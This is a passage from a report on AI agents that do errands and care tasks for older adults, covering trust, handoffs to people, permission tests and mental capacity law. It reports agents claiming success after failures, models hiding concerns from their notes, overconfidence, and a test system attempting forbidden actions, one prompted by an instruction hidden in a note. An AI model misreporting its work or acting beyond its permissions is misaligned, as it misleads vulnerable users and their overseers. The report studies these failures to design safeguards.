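An agent can also miss an emergency by giving poor advice, such as the wrong advice on chest pain that 27% of Denecke and Gabarron's participants accepted. An and colleagues cite research suggesting that most conversational agents for health might not be able to manage a crisis or give urgent medical advice. That research predates current models, and there is little evidence on how often today's agents miss emergencies or raise false alarms in older people's homes.

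One failure can have lasting effects on an older user's trust. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of older adults. In one of them, a man with cognitive impairment was out walking when his GPS phone failed. He stopped using mobile phones for a while, and regained his trust only after his partner introduced a new phone that proved reliable. This is a single case, but the review also found that bad experiences with one technology often reduced older people's trust in other kinds, while good experiences tended to build trust only in the same brand or type.

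### Tasks wrongly reported as done

Suppose an agent tells a man that it has renewed his blood-pressure prescription when the pharmacy rejected the request. If he remembers that the tablets usually arrive on Tuesday, he will suspect a problem by Wednesday. A man with poor memory may rely on the agent's record and have nothing to check it against. A weekly visitor might notice the empty box, but without one he may not find out until he has missed several doses.

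In the robot tests, agents claimed success after most of their failures, which suggests that the danger is real, but the tests involved no older users or prescriptions. Wu and colleagues found a related problem when they examined 220 deceived runs in which the model raised a specific concern near the end and wrote a note with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of its notes. Anyone who followed the errand through the notes would have seen no sign of trouble. A message such as "I've paid the deposit" can therefore be true and still omit the agent's reason for doubting that the payment was wise.

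### Over-reliance and loss of practice

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output or action when one should have questioned it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured it in people who looked for answers with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate, and those with higher digital literacy were more accurate. When it was right, trust improved accuracy. Telling everyone to be more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. The study was not specific to older adults.

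There is little basis for assuming that older people trust AI too much or too little. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* summarises earlier studies in which older adults trusted automation, self-driving cars and customer-service chatbots more than younger adults did, but trusted voice assistants less. Experience with the particular technology may matter more than age.

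*Helping the Helper* shows how over-reliance could arise even without much trust in AI. Experts judged GPT-4o's solutions to technology problems accurate 69% of the time, and older participants were highly confident that they could follow these solutions. Their confidence doesn't mean they believed the solutions were correct, but clear instructions give a reader little reason to stop. A person who does not understand the original problem has no independent way to tell that a step is wrong.

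However, in a representative survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many reported checking AI output, for example against other online resources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). People may overstate such habits. Checking an action is also harder than checking an answer, because the user would have to know what else the agent could have done.

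Loss of skill happens more slowly, and researchers have documented the fear of it far better than the loss itself. The older people who worried in interviews that an agent would do their thinking for them were describing what they expected to happen. An argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in the 1980s supports this worry. She argued that automation takes away the routine practice people need and then leaves them to deal with the hard cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) applies her argument to working-age adults who use AI. The argument could apply equally to an older woman who has not paid a bill herself for three years when her agent stops working.

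To measure such a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow people for months, with some doing a task themselves and others delegating it, and then ask everyone to do it unaided. People often delegate a task because they already find it difficult, so without a comparison group, researchers could mistake the effects of illness for those of the agent. The risk applies only to skills a person still has. A man who has been unable to read his bank statements since a stroke does not lose that ability when an agent reads them to him.

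### Constant monitoring and less human contact

In Huang's vignette experiment, perceived autonomy fell modestly under a more intensive care system. Most other evidence on monitoring comes from what people said. Of the 59 studies that Risvy and colleagues reviewed, 11 reported worries about losing control of personal data, 12 about hacking and 11 about who receives the information. One older person rejected a mobile phone from the family because of how a daughter might use it: "She'll never leave me alone; she'll torture me!"

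Such fears are worth taking seriously because they show what people want, but they don't reliably predict how people will feel later. In the same research, several older adults at first resisted phones their children had given them, but some were using and trusting them within months. Others lost trust after a security breach.

It is also unclear whether agents reduce human contact. A son who gets a reassuring report every evening might stop phoning his mother, or he might keep phoning but talk about something other than her tablets. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that current evaluations of deployed robots cannot show whether conversational companion robots add to human contact or displace it. The same uncertainty applies to agents that carry out tasks. An agent that replaces a trip to the pharmacy may also remove the only conversation someone has that day, but a housebound person who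 was making no such trips would not lose that contact.

### Acting compared with leaving someone without help

For many older people, the realistic alternative to an AI agent is a long wait or no help at all, though warnings about agents often compare a faulty agent with a careful human helper. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* notes that chatbots may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who face language barriers or have no access to health care. Spruill describes Heather Ruby, whose husband had cancer and who used ChatGPT in the middle of the night to ask how to care for him and whether her anger was healthy. Few services answer questions at that hour, and Ruby thought ChatGPT filled a gap that human support could not fill at the time. She has since built an AI app for caregivers, so she is not a neutral witness.

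Many users also report benefits. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging, 80% of Americans aged 50 and over who had used a voice assistant in the past year said it helped them live independently and safely at home. The figure was 96% for AI-powered home security devices. These figures may overstate the benefit, because people who found a device useless had probably stopped using it and the poll had no comparison group. A review by An and colleagues found mixed results on how conversational agents affect older adults' health.

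Refusing help can also be harmful. *The Watchtower Imperative* lists two main documented harms from AI to people aged 65 and over: fraud with cloned voices, and insurers' alleged use of predictive software to deny care after a hospital stay. These tools are not caregiving agents, but the alleged denials are a reminder that a system that does less for people is not automatically safer.

There are still serious reasons to limit an agent's autonomy. An older person without help usually knows it and can ask a neighbour. A mistaken agent can leave her worse off and convinced that the matter is settled. A fault in a popular agent can affect thousands of households on the same day, far more than the one affected by a forgetful daughter. The poor eyesight or memory that may lead someone to need an agent can also prevent her from catching its mistakes.

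One of Wu and colleagues' experiments makes it possible to put rough numbers on the trade-off. With three of the models, they added a sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams. The agents then fell for 24 percentage points fewer scams, but they also completed 3 percentage points fewer errands on legitimate sites. Suppose that one in every hundred sites an agent visits is fraudulent, that a successful scam costs the user *L*, and that a completed errand is worth *V* to her. The warning is worthwhile when

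0.01 × 0.24 × *L* > 0.99 × 0.03 × *V*,

which means that *L* must be more than about 12 times *V*. If the errand is a convenience worth $10, the warning pays for itself once a typical scam costs more than about $124. If a housebound man has no other way to get food that week and the order is worth $200 to him, the figure is about $2,500. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and results from rebuilt websites may not carry over to real ones. But the calculation shows that the right amount of caution depends on what happens to the errand when the agent stops. If the agent tells the man that it did not place the order, and his daughter can place it that afternoon, stopping costs him very little.

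## Handoff points where a person should decide

A handoff point is where an agent must pass a decision or a responsibility to a person. For example, if an agent abandons a housebound man's food order because the website looks fraudulent, somebody else has to get him food. Designers have to choose these points and decide what the agent does if nobody responds.

### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose Joan's phone agent also renews her blood-pressure prescription. It could involve her or her daughter in four ways.

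| | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | "Your tablets will arrive on Tuesday." | Nothing changes |
| Approval | "The pharmacy only has another brand. Shall I accept it?" | The agent does not accept the other brand |
| Escalation | The pharmacy rejects the renewal, so the agent asks what to do | The agent tries someone else or follows a fallback |
| Transfer of responsibility | Joan's daughter agrees to sort it out with the doctor | The agent keeps the task |

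A handoff requires someone to accept the decision, so even an urgent notification is not enough on its own. If the agent texts Joan's daughter that the pharmacy has rejected the renewal, she may assume that the agent or the doctor is dealing with it. Hospital staff face the same problem at shift changes. *Inadequate hand-off communication*, an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, defines a handoff as a "transfer and acceptance" of responsibility for care. By that definition, the daughter takes over only when she replies that she will ring the doctor.

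*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from an escalation, where it pauses only if it judges that it cannot or should not continue. Asking for approval before every payment is a checkpoint. Escalation spares people many questions, but it depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. Joan's agent had no doubt that "the clinic" meant Mill Road, so it would not have escalated. A checkpoint that showed her the destination would have given her a chance to correct it.

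The person also needs enough information to decide. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that escalation is ineffective if the person lacks context, time or expertise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the message include the original goal, the reason for stopping and a suggested next step. A message such as "The pharmacy won't renew Joan's tablets until she has a blood-pressure check. I suggest booking one" would help Joan's daughter much more than "Prescription error".

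The guide's example is a system that gives advice on managing blood glucose. When a safety component's confidence in the advice falls below 0.7, it sends the advice, the concern and a more cautious alternative to a "caregiver node". This node is another software agent, which decides whether to involve a human clinician. A family that heard "it escalates to the caregiver" could easily think a person sees every doubtful case.

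People are often unavailable, so one request may not be enough. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes planning a handoff as a sequence of conditional steps, where some pass control to someone and others allow more time for the decision. Joan's agent might ask her first, ask her daughter an hour later, and ask the pharmacy to hold the order overnight if neither replies.

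### Grounds for a handoff

**An irreversible action** gives the agent a reason to ask first, because nobody can undo a mistake afterwards. Safin and Balta point out that whether an action is reversible does not depend on who authorises it. An email that Joan approved is as hard to recall as one she never saw. Designers can sometimes avoid the need to ask by making the action reversible, for example by having the agent save an email as a draft or fill a shopping basket without placing the order.

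**Serious harm** is a separate reason for a person to decide, because a reversible action can do damage before anyone reverses it. For example, if an agent turns down a frail man's heating on a freezing night, he may be asleep and unable to turn it back up, even though doing so takes only one tap.

**Uncertainty** can be about what the person wants or what is happening. If two clinics fit Joan's calendar, she can say which one. If one sensor suggests that a man has fallen and another that he is walking around, someone may have to check on him.

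**Consent is doubtful** when an older adult seems confused about what they are agreeing to, or objects to something they accepted months ago. More accurate software would not remove the need for a person to decide, because the doubt is about whether the agent may act at all.

**Disclosure to others** can be unwelcome even when the information is correct and the recipient means well. An reports that older adults want oversight of how agents share their personal data, particularly with healthcare providers.

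**Failure to confirm an outcome** calls for a handoff after the agent has acted. If the pharmacy accepts the renewal but no tablets arrive by Wednesday, somebody has to find out where they are, even though there is nothing left to approve.

### What people want to approve

Some of these grounds matched what users wanted in a small study. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

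| Task | Wanted it to ask first | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 2.40 | 3.80 |

In a task that included sending an email, all 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part, although they had asked the agent to send the email. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it, but still expected it to pause in case some context needed adding or removing. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user thinks the agent did the work well enough but wishes it had asked before taking the last step.

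They suggest that students wanted approval because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone did not have this effect. The assignment task had the highest stakes, yet students wanted approval for it least. But the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, so there was little to approve. Students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, which may explain some of their caution. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once.

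These were students, not older adults, and they could read a draft email in seconds. Someone with poor eyesight might find the same approval step tiring, or might want it more because they could not easily check what the agent had sent.

Some evidence about physical movement comes from older people themselves. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four adults in their seventies and eighties about a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the home. After watching videos of both, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved. One wanted to be told how the cart would move around indoors, and another wanted to adjust the drawers' speed to avoid being startled.

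A closing drawer can pinch fingers before anyone has time to object, so asking first is safer than letting people cancel. But the four participants did not want to be asked before every movement. All of them wanted the cart to come automatically when both their hands were full, and two liked the idea of the medicine drawer opening along with a spoken reminder. One participant wanted the cart to approach as a seat only on request.

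So whether the cart needs permission might depend on what the person is doing. Four people's reactions to videos cannot show whether asking permission would prevent injuries, or whether the participants would still want to be asked after living with the furniture for a month.

### A rule for asking or acting

A simple calculation can help an agent choose between asking and acting. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, *H* the harm that the mistake would do, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone. If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it asks, and the person always catches the mistake, the only cost is *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

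*p* × *H* > *c*.

As an invented example, suppose the agent has a 5% chance of error and an interruption does 1 unit of harm. The agent should ask before making a booking that would do 40 units of harm if it were wrong, because the expected harm is 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, which is more than the harm of interrupting. It doesn't need to ask before sending a reminder that would do 2 units of harm if it were wrong, because the expected harm is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units.

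*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early program that chose when to act and when to ask a person. The program, LookOut, read a user's email and guessed whether they wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or draft the appointment. Horvitz gave each option a value from 0 to 1, depending on whether the user wanted the help.

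The same approach works for groceries. Suppose Mary usually places an order on Friday but has not done so this week. The agent could use these invented values:

| | Mary wants the order | Mary does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Place the order | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If there is a 50% chance that she wants the order, doing nothing is worth 0.6 on average, asking 0.75 and ordering 0.5, so the agent should ask. With these values, the agent should do nothing when the chance is below about 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and place the order above 78%.

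#### Whether the answer would help

The simple rule assumes that asking reveals the mistake. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for agents built on language models. The agent considers the possible answers to a question, estimates how much an answer would improve its decision on average, and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same decision.

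"Shall I pay $18 for Thursday's 9:50 car to the clinic?" was a poor question for Joan because she would say yes whether the car was going to Mill Road or to the eye clinic. To include this in the rule, let *d* be the chance that the answer exposes the mistake. The question is then worth asking when *p* × *H* × *d* > *c*. If *d* is 0.4, the booking question is worth only 0.05 × 40 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than *c*, so it doesn't justify interrupting her.

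The expected harm of the booking is still 2, so the agent should not go ahead. It needs a better question, a different person to ask, or the option not to book.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the burden of asking a question in each condition, and that burden is hard to measure in a real home.

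#### What an interruption costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between the disruption of being notified, the effort of answering and the harm from delaying the task. These could vary a lot among older people. A notification is disruptive for a man who has just fallen asleep, answering is hard for a woman who has trouble finding words, and a delay matters most when the pharmacy is about to close.

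In their mathematical model, an agent waiting for a person's answer can work on other parts of the task or search existing records for the answer. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. Joan's agent could search her email for the appointment letter before calling her, or while waiting for her to pick up the phone.

Wang and colleagues also prove that when several agents send questions to the same person, no method that ranks each agent's question in isolation is always best. In 864 simulated cases, their coordinated method reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. A household with separate agents for rides, food and medicine might therefore do better with one queue of questions than with three. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is doubtful when they are confused and often doubtful when they are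 busy.

#### Tasks with many steps

Small risks can add up over a long task. Suppose Mary's agent picks 30 grocery items, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that would do 2 units of harm. The expected harm per item is 0.1 units, too little to justify a question, but for the whole order it is 3 units. Showing her the full basket once is worthwhile even if it burdens her twice as much as an ordinary question.

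Longer errands are also worth checking before the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they should save the most time, given that an early mistake can spoil everything after it. When 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks with those checks took 13.54% less time on average. The study was not about older adults, and an extra check may take longer for someone who reads slowly. One participant in an earlier part of the research said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but many users of caregiving agents could not do the task themselves.

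### When an agent misjudges its own chance of error

All these calculations need an estimate of *p*, and agents tend to underestimate it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that an agent using Google's Gemini predicted a 77% success rate on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time, so it put its chance of failure at 23% instead of 78%. On a task where failure would do 4 units of harm and interrupting a person would do 1, such an agent would calculate an expected harm of 0.92, instead of the correct 3.12, and carry on.

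Telling an agent to look for faults in its work improved its confidence estimates, but it remained overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence consistently exceeded actual success rates across three methods. The scores still helped separate likely successes from likely failures. A designer could therefore have an agent ask a person about the decisions it is least confident about, without treating "90% sure" as a 90% chance of success.

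Training can narrow the gap between an agent's confidence and its actual success rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks and reduced the average gap from 0.42 to below 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained agent was good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Joan's errand was the second kind of problem, since booking a ride is easy and the agent had done it before.

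Designers therefore have a reason to put fixed checkpoints before actions they already know are serious, and to let the agent use its own estimates to decide about smaller ones.

### Why permission has to be a separate condition

Suppose an agent could estimate every probability perfectly. It would still need a separate check on whether it was allowed to act.

Suppose Mary told her agent last week to stop sharing health information with her daughter. Today a hospital sends the date of a scan, and her daughter could drive her there. The agent estimates a 1% chance that telling the daughter would cause trouble, with a harm of 40. The expected harm is 0.4, which is less than the harm of interrupting Mary, so under the ask-or-act rule the agent would tell the daughter without asking Mary. Even if the estimate is right and Mary gets her lift without any trouble, the agent has disobeyed her instruction.

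The rule also lets the agent risk more harm without asking when asking is inconvenient. If Mary is asleep and the burden of waking her is 5 instead of 1, the agent would accept five times as much expected harm before it asked. In this kind of calculation, enough convenience can outweigh any other consideration, including a refusal.

The agent must not share the information without Mary's current consent, however good the reasons for sharing it look. This hard condition is simpler than counting ignoring her wishes as a very large harm, perhaps 1,000. Under that approach, her protection would depend on the agent's estimate of how likely it was to be going against her wishes. If it put that chance at 0.05%, the expected harm would be only 0.5, and it would go ahead.

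Hard conditions sometimes block an action that would have helped. Mary might miss her lift, for example. The agent can make this less likely by telling her about the scan and asking whether it may tell her daughter this once. An emergency may leave no time to ask, so Mary or the care service has to decide in advance whom the agent may call if she falls.

A person can give an agent permission in advance instead of approving each action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of delegating. They propose that people set rules and escalation conditions beforehand, then revise them after seeing what the agent did. For example, an older adult might allow her agent to share appointment times with her daughter but never test results.

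*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of permitted actions a "delegation envelope". An action is inside the envelope only if every condition holds. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. When software must infer whether a condition holds, the paper requires greater confidence for more severe actions.

Even a strict permission test cannot confirm what a person meant. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) criticises using the word "verified" for two different checks. Software can establish with certainty that a fare is below $25, but it can only estimate whether the ride matches Joan's intention. Her trip to Mill Road would have passed every permission check, because she had authorised the booking, the payment and the card. An agent therefore needs both the permission test and a way to question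 its own understanding, and passing one should not excuse it from the other.

### Medda and Gong's design for dementia care

In Medda and Gong's design for dementia care at home, no action can go ahead without permission. A language model interprets events and proposes actions, a separate program with fixed rules decides whether each action is allowed, and a third component carries out the allowed ones. The model cannot change the person's consent, authorised contacts or care plan, so it cannot authorise its own proposals by rewriting those records.

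Every possible action belongs to one of five classes.

| Class | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and update the record | Note a routine event without contacting anyone |
| A1 | Propose or explain | Suggest a review of a changed sleep pattern |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that the care plan already authorises | Deliver a reminder the person has consented to |
| A3 | Send the action to a named person for approval | Share a summary or start a professional review |
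| A4 | Nothing by itself | Diagnose, alter medication, restrain someone or deny a service |

An approval for an A3 action records who gave it, their role, what it covers, when it expires and which version of the care record it refers to. A general approval from months ago would not be enough. The agent has no tool for A4 actions.

#### The permission test

An action *a* is allowed only if it meets two requirements:

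*C*(*a*) × *R*(*a*) × *P*(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) = 1, and *ρ* is within the range set for *a*.

*C* is 1 if the person has consented to the action for this purpose. *R* is 1 if the requester, the recipient and the person responsible for the task all have suitable roles. *P* is 1 if the action's class permits it and any required approval is valid. *Q* is 1 if the data are good enough. Each is otherwise 0, so a single failure, such as missing consent, makes the product 0 and blocks the action even if the data are excellent.

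The other term, *ρ*, is a routing index, a score that helps decide whether the software may handle an event or should pass it to someone:

*ρ* = *αℓ* + *βh* + *γu* + *δd*.

Here *ℓ* is the likelihood of the hazard, *h* the potential harm, *u* the unresolved uncertainty and *d* the departure from the person's usual routine. The weights *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ* add up to 1, and the care service sets them for each kind of hazard. The index is not the probability of an illness.

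In this invented example, a service weights *ℓ*, *h*, *u* and *d* at 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and allows automatic reminders when the index *ρ* is at most 0.5. A dispenser has no record of a vitamin tablet, with *ℓ* = 0.6, *h* = 0.1, *u* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4. The index is 0.18 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.36, so the agent may send a reminder. If the tablet were a blood thinner with *h* = 0.9, the index would be 0.68 and the agent would have to involve a person.

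The formula adds likelihood and harm, whereas the ask-or-act rule multiplies them, so the formula can score a harmless event above a dangerous one. With the same weights, an event that is certain, harmless, rather unclear and very unusual (*ℓ* = 1, *h* = 0, *u* = 0.5, *d* = 1) scores 0.50. A rare but potentially fatal hazard (*ℓ* = 0.02, *h* = 1, *u* = 0.1, *d* = 0.1) scores about 0.44. A service that used one set of weights and one limit for everything could pass the harmless event to a person sooner than the dangerous one. Setting weights and limits separately for each hazard helps. It also helps that emergencies are not scored this way and instead follow fixed routes that the service has approved in advance.

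The planner compares actions only after they pass the test. It weighs each action's benefit against its potential harm, the work it creates for people and the remaining uncertainty. Saving a nurse's time can therefore justify choosing one permitted action over another, but it can never justify a forbidden one. If no action passes, the system refuses, asks for clarification or sends the case to a named person.

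### A dose with no record

In Medda and Gong's example, a medication device has no record of a scheduled dose. The care plan allows a reminder and specifies a route for review, but gives the agent no authority over treatment.

1. **Observe.** The software records "no dispensing event", which is all it knows. It does not record a missed dose. It then looks up the care plan and the recent history.
2. **Propose.** The planner suggests a reminder, a question, a repair or no action. The model's guess about what happened does not count as evidence that the person took or missed the tablet.
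3. **Check and act.** A reminder is an A2 action and can go out if it passes the test. A unique code stops the system from sending it again if the device repeats its message, which matters because a second reminder might prompt a second tablet. A request for professional review is A3 and waits for the named approver. If the person has withdrawn consent to contact a relative, the system does not message that relative and uses the approved service route instead.
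4. **Follow up.** If a carer accepts the task, the system records the carer's name and a deadline. Otherwise it follows the fallback and keeps the task open. A delivered message does not transfer responsibility.
5. **Close.** A repaired device, or a report that the person took the tablet from another packet, may settle the coordination task. Neither proves that the person swallowed it. Any decision about a dose that really was missed stays with a professional.

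In the last step, the agent can finish its job of finding out who is dealing with the gap while the medical question remains open. If the screen said only "resolved", a daughter might wrongly think her mother had taken the tablet.

### What the test of the design found

In the software test, the full design passed all 18 scripted cases, while the rule-based program passed two and the chatbot stand-in passed one. Three of the cases required a handoff to a person: a conflict between prescribers, a concern reported by a caregiver, and contradictory evidence of a sudden change in health. The full design made all three handoffs, and the simpler programs made none. The rule-based program also attempted five forbidden actions. The chatbot stand-in attempted six, one of which came from an instruction hidden in a free-text note.

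Medda and Gong then removed one component at a time.

| Component removed | Cases passed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Nothing |
| Record of past events | 17 | A repeated alert caused a duplicate action |
| Current care plan, consent and roles | 16 | The system contacted someone after consent was withdrawn, and acted despite a mismatch in a recipient's identity |
| Record of unfinished work | 12 | All six tasks that should have stayed open disappeared |
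| Record of outcomes | 12 | None of the five completed tasks closed, and an old request came back |
| Permission test | 13 | Five forbidden actions went ahead |
| Check for outdated records | 16 | The system accepted two outdated instructions |

Losing the permission test led to actions without the required approval, consent or evidence, whereas losing the record of unfinished work led to forgotten tasks. Fewer cases passed without the record than without the permission test, so a service that looked only at the pass rate could easily protect the record first, even though the permission test should take priority.

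The tools were simulated and no patients took part, so the results show that the software met its specification but not whether it would benefit anyone. Medda and Gong also gave every version the same ready-made interpretation of each event. The test therefore did not cover working out what a person means, which is the step at which Joan's agent failed.

Better coordination may not improve health either. A review by Howard and colleagues found, with high certainty, that case management did not reduce hospital admissions among people with dementia. Medda and Gong cite this as a reason to measure the effects of their design directly.

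The permission test also depends on records that people supply. It can check that a named approver has signed for an A3 action, but not whether that person should have the authority or whether the older person could have made the decision alone. If the record names the wrong approver, the software will accept that person's signature.

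## Who may approve when abilities change

Someone has to decide who the care record names as an approver. For a person with dementia, the right approver can differ between two decisions made on the same day.

In a hypothetical case, Ruth is 81, has mild dementia and lives alone in Leeds. An agent connected to her medicine dispenser reminds her to take her tablets and can message her daughter, Helen. Before the agent moves a reminder, reorders a prescription or sends Helen a report, someone must have the authority to approve the action.

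### Capacity for one decision at a time

Decision-specific capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test. A person lacks capacity only "in relation to a matter", and only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make that decision at that time. To be able to decide, Ruth has to manage all four of these steps:

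1. understand the information relevant to the decision
2. retain it for long enough to decide
3. use or weigh it
4. communicate her decision in some way.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, so some decisions require a person to understand much more than others. To move a reminder from eight o'clock to nine, Ruth needs to understand little more than when the alarm will sound. To stop taking a blood thinner, she would need to understand that she might have a stroke as a result. She may well be able to make the first decision but not the second.

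Remembering the information for a short time can be enough to make a decision. If at breakfast Ruth chooses nine o'clock and by lunch she has forgotten, this does not show she was unable to choose, though the agent may need to remind her of her choice.

The Act presumes that an adult has capacity, and anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor an unwise choice is enough on its own to prove it. People must also take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating her as unable to. An agent could help by asking Ruth in the morning, if that is when she thinks most clearly, and by asking one short question at a time.

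The agent would be a poor judge of the result, though. If Ruth asks the same question four times in an hour, she may be forgetting the answer or not hearing it. The agent can report the repetition, but a person has to find out the cause.

### Consent, support, instructions and proxies

An agent can get permission for an action in four ways, which are easy to confuse because each may end with someone tapping "yes" on a screen.

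| | Who decides | Effect in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ruth, if she can make this decision | Permits the action she agreed to, until she withdraws it |
| Supported decision-making | Ruth, while someone helps her understand, remember or express herself | The same as consent |
| Advance instruction | Ruth, at an earlier time | A valid refusal of a specified treatment is binding if she later loses capacity; others must consider her other written wishes but may depart from them |
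| Proxy's authority | An attorney whom Ruth appointed, or a deputy whom the Court of Protection appointed | Permits decisions within the scope of the appointment, in Ruth's best interests |

If Helen reads the agent's question aloud and Ruth answers it, Helen is supporting Ruth's decision. But Helen has made the decision herself if she taps "yes" because Ruth is taking too long, even though the agent's log could look the same in both cases.

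Suppose Ruth has made her daughter Helen her attorney under a lasting power of attorney, a document that lets a person choose a proxy in advance. Helen can use it only after registering it with the Office of the Public Guardian. If it covers health and welfare, Helen can make a decision only when Ruth lacks the capacity to make that decision herself, or when Helen reasonably believes she does. If it covers property and money, Helen can use it while Ruth still has capacity, with Ruth's permission. Helen might therefore be able to approve her mother's grocery bill while having no authority over her mother's health information.

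Without such a power, Helen does not become Ruth's legal decision-maker by being her daughter, living nearby and always answering the phone. The Act does protect people, including Helen, from liability for giving care if they have taken reasonable steps to check whether the person has capacity, reasonably believe the person lacks it, and act in the person's best interests. Anyone making a best-interests decision for Ruth should also consult Helen where that is practicable and appropriate. But if an agent records Helen as the approver because she replies fastest, it gives her a power over Ruth's decisions that Ruth never granted.

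### When safeguards don't fit the person

Some products already route decisions to relatives with little regard for what the user is able to decide. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used AI systems for health information, memory exercises, health management and companionship. Impairment was mild in 22 of them, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of the users, while seven doctors and seven relatives described how the other 14 used the systems. They identified five mechanisms that shaped what users could do.

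| Mechanism | Example | Difficulty that a user with mild impairment described |
|---|---|---|
| **AI capability constraint:** the system limits what it will say | A man asked about dizziness, and the system told him to contact a doctor | Another man sometimes wanted only "a general idea" |
| **Human oversight embedding:** a relative or clinician has to take part | An app would not change a reminder time without a second person's face recognition | A man felt that everything needed someone else's approval |
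| **Cognitive engagement maintenance:** the system prompts the user to think or remember | An app helped a man find his medicine by asking whether he had opened a certain drawer | A man who was already tired no longer wanted to use the system |
| **Human-AI relationship regulation:** the system limits long conversations | A chatbot stopped and suggested doing something else | A man found talking to the AI more convenient than talking to people |
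| **Risk transparency and control:** the system gives warnings and adjustable settings | A woman's son chose which settings to turn on | A notice about recording made a man uneasy because he did not understand it |

Meng and colleagues class the third mechanism as enabling, because it helps people take part in their own decisions, and the other four as protective. Nearly all the participants with mild impairment described some conflict between the safeguards and their autonomy. One of them, aged 67, trusted the system more because it would not diagnose his dizziness, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

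His objection is close to the idea of dignity of risk, which Meng and colleagues take from Tanis and Lewis, who argue that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks. A person protected from every mistake loses some of the standing of an adult. A man who moves his own reminder and takes a vitamin late has taken a reasonable risk, because it is small and he can understand it. The argument is weaker if he cannot understand the danger, because then he has not really accepted it.

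By that standard, the face-recognition lock on reminder times is hard to defend. A 60-year-old man with mild impairment who encountered it had thought he could just press the button himself. The app's design treated a diagnosis as proof that his judgement was poor in general, which assessing capacity separately for each decision is meant to prevent.

Meng and colleagues found that safeguards supported people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. The evidence is stronger for mild impairment, because those people spoke for themselves. Caregivers spoke for everyone with severe impairment, and one said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." Half of the caregivers were doctors, who may value supervision more than the person being supervised would.

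The researchers limit their conclusions about feelings to the 31 people they interviewed. They warn that a safeguard may seem to work smoothly because users can no longer object to it. This may also happen because people have lowered their expectations or have relatives operate the system for them. One participant with moderate impairment would once have been angry at the limits but now found that "this kind of limited information is just right for me."

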